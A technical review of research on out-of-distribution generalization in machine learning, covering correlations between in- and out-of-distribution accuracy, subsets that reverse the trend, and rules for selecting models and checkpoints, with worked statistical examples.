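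The four cases differ greatly in strength. On abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores conflicted both between epochs and between methods. On yearbook portraits, they mostly rose together, with a small conflict among the most accurate models. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the out-of-distribution score is worst-group accuracy, so these results largely repeat the conflict between average and worst-group accuracy that the experiments on subgroup weights showed. On CivilComments, the conflict was pronounced when the whole network was trainable and minimal when only the head was.

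The plots exaggerate the conflict because the researchers highlight two epochs from each run, the one with the highest ID score and the one with the highest OOD score. By definition, the first can't have a lower ID score or a higher OOD score than the second. A line through the two points therefore slopes downward whenever the epochs differ on both scores, even if all the differences are noise. The full sets of points are better evidence than the highlighted ones.

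The counts of four out of five and none out of 172 are also hard to compare, because Teney and colleagues counted small conflicts at the top of a rising trend, while Wenzel and colleagues looked for a decreasing trend across a whole plot. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

They suggest an informal ordering by size of shift, in which mild shifts produce a rising line, larger shifts produce vertical or shapeless plots and then inverse patterns, and the most extreme shifts produce a flat line. But size alone can't determine the pattern. In the two-cue example from the theory section, the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the core cue 75%. Raising the shortcut's reliability to 100% or lowering it to 80% would move the distribution by the same distance, but following the shortcut instead of the core cue would gain 25 points OOD in the first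 case and only 5 in the second. Whether the shortcut helps or hurts can also depend on which cue changes. If the core cue's reliability fell by 20 points, relying on the shortcut would help more than before, whereas the same fall in the shortcut's reliability would make relying on it harmful.

### Subsets on which the trend reverses

Teney and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that CIFAR-10 contains a subset of images on which more accurate classifiers do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search systematically for such subsets with a method called OODSelect.

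They first train hundreds or thousands of models and record whether each one classifies each OOD example correctly. Every example j then gets a weight s_j between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, while keeping the total weight near a chosen subset size S:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

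The researchers use 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. For each dataset, they report the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| OOD data | Subset size (share of OOD data) | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
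| CivilComments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (objects) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, the paper also gives a correlation of −0.60 for a subset of the same size. Correlations can be more extreme in smaller subsets, and are −0.99 for several sets of 10,000 to 30,000 X-rays.

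Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under rank correlation, which a few unusual models can't dominate. The conclusions do hold for most rows, but not for hospital 5 or PACS, where the rank correlation is positive.

### How much the subsets prove

A weaker model can lead on a large subset of the data even if it does better on only a few examples. Suppose that, out of 100 examples, two models both get 50 right and 20 wrong, only the stronger model gets another 20 right, and only the weaker one gets the last 10 right. The stronger model leads by 70% to 60%. Removing 11 of the examples that only the stronger model gets right leaves 89, on which the weaker model leads by 67.4% to 66.3%. The weaker model now leads on a subset containing 89% of the data, although it does better on only 10% of the original examples. Similarly, the result for chest X-rays doesn't mean that 77%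 of them mislead accurate models.

Such a subset exists for almost any two models. The subsets found in the search also reversed the trend among held-out models, which had played no part in it, and that result was much less obvious in advance. The reversal persisted, at a different strength, when the held-out models came from different architecture families. However, the researchers didn't hold out any examples, so the results apply to these particular images and comments rather than to a kind of input that a developer could recognise beforehand.

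Hard examples are another possible explanation. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the most misclassified examples to avoid confusing difficulty with shortcuts. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and small sets of the most misclassified examples usually had a correlation of zero. But a correlation of zero is expected if every model fails on every example, because the models' accuracy on those examples then doesn't vary. Larger sets of hard examples sometimes showed an inverse trend, down to −0.44 for the X-rays. The control works poorly for hospital 5, where the 2,500 hardest images had a rank correlation of −0.74 and the 2,500 images that OODSelect chose had one of +0.26.

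Wrong labels could also reverse the trend. In a task with two classes, a model is marked correct on a mislabelled example only if it predicts the wrong class, so better models score lower on such examples. Removing the examples that models misclassify most often would remove the obvious labelling errors but not the borderline ones.

A further test makes this explanation less likely. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the task and found positive correlations between their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the selected labels were wrong, better vision-language models should also have done worse on those subsets. The researchers caution that these correlations do not prove the models are robust, because the ID data and the selected subsets are both new to them, or possibly both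 were in their training data.

Evidence that the subsets have a common meaning is weaker. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, which shows that the search is consistent. For the X-rays, the share of patients with one group of pleural conditions rises modestly, from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset. The share with no finding barely changes (38% and 39%), which makes label shift an unlikely cause. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the other subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable, and one for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

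In one version of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues say the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. In the conference abstract, they say only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

A companion paper, *Are domain generalization benchmarks with accuracy on the line misspecified?* (2025), argues that many benchmarks lack the shifts that would harm models relying on shortcuts, and that researchers should prioritize datasets where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise with in-distribution accuracy.

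The two-cue example shows why a rising line can't rule out shortcuts. If the shortcut's reliability drops only to 80% on OOD data, models that follow it more closely still do better on both sets, so the line rises even though every model plotted uses the shortcut.

If out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on a benchmark, whether the benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. It would be a bad test of whether models use shortcuts. But if new hospitals typically resemble the benchmark, a developer can correctly expect the model with higher in-distribution accuracy to do better there. Datasets chosen because they lack this trend also can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

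Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious. They reply that some biases, such as the link between gender and occupation, appear in both training and test data. A model that uses them can have a high average score and still fail people who don't fit the pattern. This is a good reason to report subgroup scores, but those differ from the average accuracy that Miller and colleagues plot.

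### Strong trends and near-equal models

A tight line across many models says little about two models with almost the same ID accuracy. Suppose the true slope is 1, ID accuracies spread evenly over 40 points, and OOD accuracies scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the ID scores is 40²/12 ≈ 133 and that of the scatter is 9, so

$$R^2=\frac{133}{133+9}\approx0.94$$

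Among models within 0.3 points of each other, the ID variance is only 0.3²/12 = 0.0075, and R² drops to 0.0008. Nothing about the shift or the models has changed. The table gives the chance that the model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy, if the scatter is normal and independent:

| Difference in ID accuracy | Scatter of 3 points (R² = 0.94) | Scatter of 0.8 points (R² = 0.995) |
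|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 53% | 60% |
| 1 point | 59% | 81% |
| 3 points | 76% | over 99% |
| 10 points | 99% | over 99% |

The right-hand column roughly matches the fit on CIFAR-10.1, although Miller and colleagues computed R² on the probit scale. Even in that column, an ID lead of 0.3 points would predict which model has higher OOD accuracy only slightly better than chance. The ID gains in *Baszta* were slightly smaller than that, so its reversals are compatible with a strong linear trend across a broader set of models.

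Researchers can also narrow the range of ID accuracy by accident. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy, got 98–99% for all of them, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. The study could hardly have found a correlation with so little variation in ID accuracy.

Results on Camelyon17 depend heavily on the choice of models. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, and Teney and colleagues found inverse trends. Yet among the 944 models of Salaudeen and colleagues, the correlation was 0.99 for one unseen hospital and 0.80 for the other. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.81 and 0.48, so a minority of weak models probably accounts for part of the trend. Salaudeen and colleagues also use a different standard, counting any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.09.

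### Why a trend doesn't give the effect of one choice

Models in these plots differ in many ways at once, and the largest differences, such as architecture or the amount of training data, determine the slope. A smaller choice can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy with little effect on the fit. Suppose three architectures have ID accuracies of 60%, 80% and 95% and OOD accuracies of 50%, 70% and 85%, and a new pooling operator raises ID accuracy by 0.5 points and lowers OOD accuracy by 3 points in each. A line through all six models, with and without the operator, has an R² of 0.985, about the same as on FMoW, even though the operator reduced robustness in every architecture.

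To measure the effect of a training choice, researchers need to compare models that differ only in that choice, over several seeds. Miller and colleagues came close to this by varying regularisation, model size and training length, but their experiments cover wide ranges of in-distribution accuracy and don't address class weights or pooling.

Teney and colleagues included class balancing by resampling in their comparison of methods. For predicting readmission from hospital records from different periods, full balancing gave the best models on both ID and OOD data, and ordinary training was clearly worse on both. This result, based on ten seeds per method, is the opposite of the class-weight result in *Baszta*.

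## Experiments on how models are selected

A trend across many models does little to help a developer choose between two with nearly the same ID score. Teney and colleagues argue that choosing by ID score can discard the more robust models. To test whether another selection rule works better, researchers keep the candidate models fixed and change only the rule.

### Four selection rules

Suppose a developer has labelled images from three hospitals and needs a model for a fourth. Under source validation, the developer holds back some images from each of the three hospitals and picks the model that scores best on those images. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains a model with each candidate setting three times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and averages the scores on the hospitals left out. The developer then trains a final model on all three hospitals,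 using the setting with the best average.

A separate OOD set would consist of labelled images from a fifth hospital, used only to select a model. Oracle selection uses labelled images from the fourth hospital itself.

| Rule | Labelled data needed for choosing | Extra training per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Held-out examples from the training domains | None |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | Several training domains, with a record of which example came from which | One model per domain |
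| Separate OOD set | Examples from outside both the training domains and the target | None |
| Oracle selection | Examples from the target | None |

Leave-one-domain-out validation looks more like the real task, but it scores models trained on two hospitals instead of three, and the best setting for two may not be the best for three. It also tests only three shifts between hospitals, and the fourth hospital may differ in some other way.

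Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no selection rule that relies on source data alone can be right for every target. If two candidates disagree on some input, one possible target contains only that input, labelled with the first candidate's answer, and another contains only that input, labelled with the second's. The source data are identical in both cases, so no rule is guaranteed to pick the better candidate in both. However, the proof allows any target, and it does not show how often this happens with realistic ones.

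### DomainBed and the tuned baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared training methods and treated the selection rule as part of each method, so that a method without one was incomplete. Its test framework, DomainBed, covered seven datasets, nine baseline methods and three selection rules (all those in the table except the separate OOD set), according to *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026). With everything implemented rigorously, ERM often matched or beat methods designed for unseen domains.

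Lu and colleagues compared 16 methods for recognising activities from body-worn sensors. Oracle selection, which uses the target data, gave nearly 2 points more accuracy than source validation. If a researcher tuned a new method on the target data and the ERM baseline by source validation, the new method would look almost 2 points better even if the two were identical.

When every method used the same rule, the choice of rule had less effect on the ranking. With a convolutional network, ERM++ (a version of ERM with an improved training procedure) came first under both rules, while plain ERM moved from 11th under source validation to 8th under oracle selection. Switching to a transformer had a larger effect, dropping ERM++ to 14th. Plain ERM's middling rank also shows that DomainBed's finding doesn't hold on every benchmark. It did hold on a larger benchmark in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based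 Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026), where none of 12 alternative training objectives was significantly more accurate than ERM on average.

### The bias from picking a winner

Choosing a model by its score on a dataset makes that score too optimistic. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests each on 400 examples. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

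$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

or 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner's measured accuracy will be about 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points too high. It will look like 83%, and on fresh data it will return to 80%. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equal candidates | Average excess in the winner's score (standard error of 2 points) |
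|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

These figures are for models whose errors are independent. Models tested on the same examples tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the bias. At an error correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large.

Choosing a model on a noisy set can still be worthwhile if the candidates' true accuracies differ. Suppose those accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner of ten then leads the average by 3.4 points on the selection set, of which 0.7 points are real. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the lead is 4.4 points and half of it is real. The developer gets a better model than by picking at random but needs other data to measure its accuracy. The same applies to the baseline that *Baszta* chose partly by OOD score.

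Oracle selection also has this bias if the researcher picks and scores the model on the same target examples. The gap between oracle selection and source validation then overstates what better selection could achieve.

### How much source validation misses

Napoli and Borin measured this gap in over 410,000 training runs. Their models recognise activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs from three seconds of smartphone motion data. In the cross-dataset setting, they trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth. In the cross-position setting, they trained on phones worn at three places on the body and tested on a fourth. They repeated this until they had tested on every dataset and position.

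Each model was evaluated every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run. Source validation picks the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the best average accuracy on the training domains, and oracle selection picks the one with the best target accuracy. Both choose from the same run, so their results differ only because of the checkpoint they pick. The table shows gains over plain ERM, in points, for models that combine up to three kinds of change: a different training objective, self-supervised pretraining and a modified architecture.

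| Kinds of change | Cross-dataset, source validation | Cross-dataset, oracle | Cross-position, source validation | Cross-position, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.82 | +1.42 | +1.38 | +3.35 |
| Two | +2.53 | +3.53 | +2.14 | +6.48 |
| Three | +2.31 | +4.31 | +2.00 | +7.61 |

With all three kinds of change, source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle gain across datasets and 26% across positions. With only two kinds, it recovered 72% and 33%. The selection rule also affects which recipe looks best, since adding the third change seems to do slight harm under source validation but helps in both settings under oracle selection.

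The percentages are inexact. Each oracle checkpoint is the best of about 100 on the same target data used to score it, so some of the oracle gain is luck. The 5.6-point gap in the cross-position setting with three changes is probably too large to be luck alone.

The source-validation gains are also inflated, because each row averages the ten configurations with the highest target accuracy, which a developer couldn't have identified without target labels. The ten come from 19 candidates for one change, 96 for two and 144 for three. If all the candidates were equally good and differed only by measurement error, the ten best would still average about 0.7, 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors above the true value. Some of the apparent benefit of combining changes may therefore come from having more combinations to pick from.

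The comparison covers only the choice of checkpoint within a run. A developer must also choose the training recipe and its hyperparameters, and relying on source validation for those choices could sacrifice more or less out-of-distribution accuracy than it does for checkpoints.

### Inflated estimates and wrong choices

A model's score on familiar data can greatly overstate how well it will do on new data and still help identify the best model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on language models to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to hijack an AI assistant through an email it reads. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

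Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Probes on the language model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 under this method and 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can often predict the label by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. But the probe's accuracy also fell on a dataset that was half malicious, from 94.5% to 69.1%.

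These figures show that cross-validation gave an inflated estimate. They do not show that it led to a wrong choice, because both AUCs describe the same kind of probe. A wrong choice requires at least two candidates and a different winner under each estimate. Fomin's results for four language models allow a rough check:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets withheld |
|---|---|---|
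| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

A developer who chose by cross-validation would have picked Gemma, which also has the highest AUC on withheld datasets, although the cross-validation estimate of that AUC was off by 0.079. Cross-validation ranks the other models less reliably, since Llama comes last by one measure and a close second by the other. The cross-validation scores span only 0.003, so they are weak evidence of which probe is better.

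Part of the drop may come from computing the AUC on pooled predictions from different probes, one for each withheld dataset. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between withheld datasets. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

### Choosing by the worst group

Another option is to choose by worst-group accuracy. This makes sense when the target contains the same groups in different proportions. If a share w_g of the target belongs to group g and accuracy within each group stays the same, the target accuracy is

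$$\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g\;\ge\;\min_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

so the model with the best worst-group accuracy has the best guaranteed minimum. Suppose model A is right on 98% of the majority and 60% of a minority, and model B on 95% and 88%. With a minority share of 5%, A scores 96.1% and B 94.7%, and source validation picks A. Once the minority exceeds about 10% of the target, B is more accurate. Reweighting the training loss by subgroup pursues the same aim during training, but a developer can choose between finished models this way with group labels on the validation data alone.

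Selecting a model by its lowest group score is noisy. If the scores on three groups each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their average is 1.2 points, but that of the lowest score is still 2 points if one group is clearly the hardest. The standard error is larger for rare groups because they have fewer validation examples. Selecting by the worst class has the same problem when that class is as rare as vulgarity is in *Baszta*'s OOD set.

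The argument for selecting models by their worst group is weaker when the target is a new domain rather than a new mix of known groups. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule of this kind on PACS (images in four styles, from photographs to sketches) and on reviews of four types of product. Each test used three domains for training and the fourth as the target. Zaveri trained each candidate setting three times, each time holding out one training domain for scoring, and gave equal weight to the average and the lowest of the three scores. The worst domain therefore counted for two thirds of the total and the other two for one sixth each.

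Zaveri repeated each search ten times, comparing 100 candidate settings each time. Compared with source validation, the rule changed balanced accuracy on the target, the accuracy measure used throughout this study, by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). It did not help on the worst target either, where average accuracy went from 52.9% to 53.0% on PACS and stayed at 79.9% on the reviews. Giving the lowest score less weight raised accuracy slightly on PACS, though within the noise, and still lowered it on the reviews.

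### A domain-aware rule tested on new datasets

A researcher can also overfit the selection rule. Trying several rules on the same benchmarks and reporting the best one introduces the same bias as choosing a model that way. Zaveri therefore separated the design of a new rule from its test.

For the design, Zaveri used two image collections, VLCS and Office-Home, which provide eight target domains. For every target, the study trained the same 64 settings of the learning rate, dropout and similar hyperparameters, and measured the target accuracy of all of them. With these results in view, Zaveri settled on a rule with two steps. It keeps the 16 settings with the best source-validation scores, and from these it picks the one with the highest value of

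$$\text{mean}-\text{standard deviation}$$

over the withheld training domains. The first step excludes settings that do badly on familiar data, and the second favours those that do well on every withheld domain.

Zaveri then applied the rule, without further changes, to two collections that had not been used to design it. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO contains synthetic images of the back seats of ten car models. Zaveri did five training runs per target for each setting chosen by either rule.

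| Collection | Targets | Change from source validation | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 and 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 and 7 |
| Average, equal weight per collection | 14 | +0.097 points (−0.685 to +0.960) | 5 and 9 |

On all 14 targets, the new rule picked a setting with a better mean-minus-deviation score than the one chosen by source validation, as it was designed to do. Only five of these settings were more accurate on the target. The differences in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

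Some of this variation is chance. When only the random seed changed, the target accuracy of a single setting typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. If the runs are independent, the difference between two five-run averages on TerraIncognita has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Averaging that difference over four targets lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points, which is still larger than the gain of 0.444 points.

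The design data suggest that source validation had left little to gain. Across the eight targets, the setting it chose scored an average of 0.94 points below the best of the 64. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because taking the highest of 64 noisy measurements tends to overstate the best score. The settings varied in performance, with the best beating the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points depending on the target. Choosing by the mean over withheld domains would have fallen 2.06 points short of the best on average, and choosing by the mean minus the deviation, without the first step, would have fallen 1.16 points short.

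Which rule ranked the candidates better depended on the dataset. On Office-Home, the mean over withheld domains had a rank correlation of 0.98 with target accuracy, compared with 0.94 for source validation. On VLCS, the mean over withheld domains had a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for source validation. A good overall ranking did not guarantee a good choice, because a high correlation is little help in choosing between near-equal candidates, as with the trends across many models.

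Zaveri also compared ten rules on all four collections after seeing the results. The frozen rule did best, gaining 0.086 points. Zaveri then chose a rule using three collections and applied it to the fourth, which lost 0.425 points on average, so rules that looked good on some benchmarks did not reliably help on others.

The null result doesn't show that the frozen rule and source validation are equally good. The interval includes a gain of almost 1 point, which some developers would find worthwhile, and a loss of 0.7 points. The training runs were also short, at 200 updates, and changed only the last part of one pretrained network. The candidates did not differ in class weights or pooling. Most importantly for a developer who can label new data, both rules used only the training domains, so the study did not test choosing a model on a separate OOD set.

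This also does not conflict with Fomin's finding, because withholding whole domains can reveal that a score is inflated without being any better at picking the best model. Selecting models this way also takes a lot of compute. The frozen rule needed 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for source validation.

### Choosing between near-equal checkpoints

Liu and colleagues used predicted probabilities as well as accuracy to select checkpoints. They kept every checkpoint whose source-validation accuracy was within 0.5 points of the best, then picked the one with the best probabilities on the source data, measured by calibration error within each class and average cross-entropy loss. They fixed the tolerance and these measures on one dataset, then tested the rule on two others, in 360 training runs with 51 checkpoints each.

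Target accuracy was 0.21 points higher on average than when models were chosen by source accuracy, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly. Average loss fell by 0.030 (interval 0.012 to 0.048), and calibration error also fell. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 360 runs as independent although the runs share eight target domains. Several ways of combining the two measures were also compared on the test runs, so the choice among them is exploratory.

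Despite the average gain, 118 of the 540 runs lost target accuracy, 76 of them by at least 1 point. The 540 runs include those used to develop the rule.

The accuracy filter was essential. When Liu and colleagues selected models by calibration error alone on one dataset, they ended up with the model from before training began in about 95% of runs, and its accuracy on the target data was around 2%. Such a model has excellent calibration because it gives every class a similar, very low probability and is right about as often as those probabilities imply. A developer who selects for a robustness measure other than accuracy also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

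*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports another null result. The researchers trained over 5,000 image models and tested them on new combinations of familiar properties, such as a small blue cube when the training data had included small cubes and blue objects but no small blue cubes. Selection measures designed for this shift did no better than ordinary validation on 10% of the training data.

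### Whether one OOD set predicts another

Developers who select models using a separate OOD set hope that its shift resembles the one the model will face in deployment. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested how far results on one OOD set carry over to others. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge the relation between two sentences. They took the training examples from one of two standard datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and used the other and six more datasets as OOD tests.

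Two OOD scores can rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this common cause, Boglioni and colleagues computed partial correlations. At each checkpoint t, they recorded the ID score and the score on each OOD set d, and fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. The residual is what the curve leaves unexplained:

$$e_t^{\,d}=s_t^{\,d}-f_d\big(s_t^{\,\mathrm{ID}}\big),\qquad \rho_{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{\,d_1},e^{\,d_2}\big)$$

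A positive ρ means that checkpoints which do better than expected on one OOD set also tend to do so on the other. A small example shows how it can differ from the ordinary correlation:

| ID score | OOD set A | Predicted A | OOD set B | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 |
| 90 | 82 | 80 | 64 | 65 |

The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.94 because both rise with the ID score. After controlling for the ID score, the residuals are +2, −2, −2, +2 on A and −1, +1, +1, −1 on B, so the partial correlation is −1. Among checkpoints with similar ID scores, a developer who chose by score on A would have picked the ones that did worse on B.

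Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations. The same two OOD sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models did not have stronger correlations, and the correlations did not differ consistently between the two training collections. A model's scores could also differ widely across OOD sets. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, reached 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

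These results come from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, with three runs per model. Consecutive checkpoints resemble each other, so a correlation within so few runs can be strong by chance, and some of the sign changes may be noise. The study also covers one task and compares stages of training rather than different training choices. Two pooling methods or class weightings might differ in the same direction on most OOD sets even if checkpoints do not.

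The finding matters most when candidates have nearly equal ID scores, because the choice between them then depends on the OOD set. It gives little reason to rely on a single OOD set, but it doesn't show that OOD validation is useless. Results are more likely to carry over to the target if the OOD set comes from the same kind of source, such as last month's posts from the forum where the model will run, than if it is an arbitrary benchmark.

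### Separate OOD sets for selection and testing

A developer who can label some shifted data should split it by source into selection and test sets. Splitting a single OOD set randomly in half removes the winner's bias, because the test half had no influence on the choice. But both halves have the same shift, so a good test result doesn't show that the model will do well under a different shift. A developer with labelled posts from four outside forums, for example, could use three to select a model and keep the fourth for the final test.

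Before training, the developer fixes the candidates, the score and the selection rule. Each candidate gets several seeds, and those with clearly lower ID scores drop out. Zaveri's results give some reason for keeping this shortlist short. When the frozen rule chose a setting ranked second to eighth by source validation, it won on five targets and lost on three, and when it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth, it lost on all six. (He noticed this pattern after the test, so it is only a hint.)

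From the remaining candidates, the developer picks the one with the highest average score across the selection sets, or the highest minimum score if failure on any one forum would be serious. Every set needs examples of each class in realistic proportions, including harmless text, which *Baszta*'s OOD set lacked. The developer also fits decision thresholds and calibration at this stage, using the selection or validation data.

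The final test then compares two models on the untouched set, the chosen one and the one that source validation would have picked. If only the chosen model is tested, the developer learns how good it is but not whether the OOD data improved the choice. If both are tested on the same n examples and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of them, the standard error of their difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

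which is 1 point for 1,000 examples. A real difference of 2 points would then be just about detectable, while one of 0.3 points, the size of the ID gains in *Baszta*, would take tens of thousands of examples.

The final set can be used this way only once. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to pick another model, that set has become a selection set, and the next model needs a new test set.
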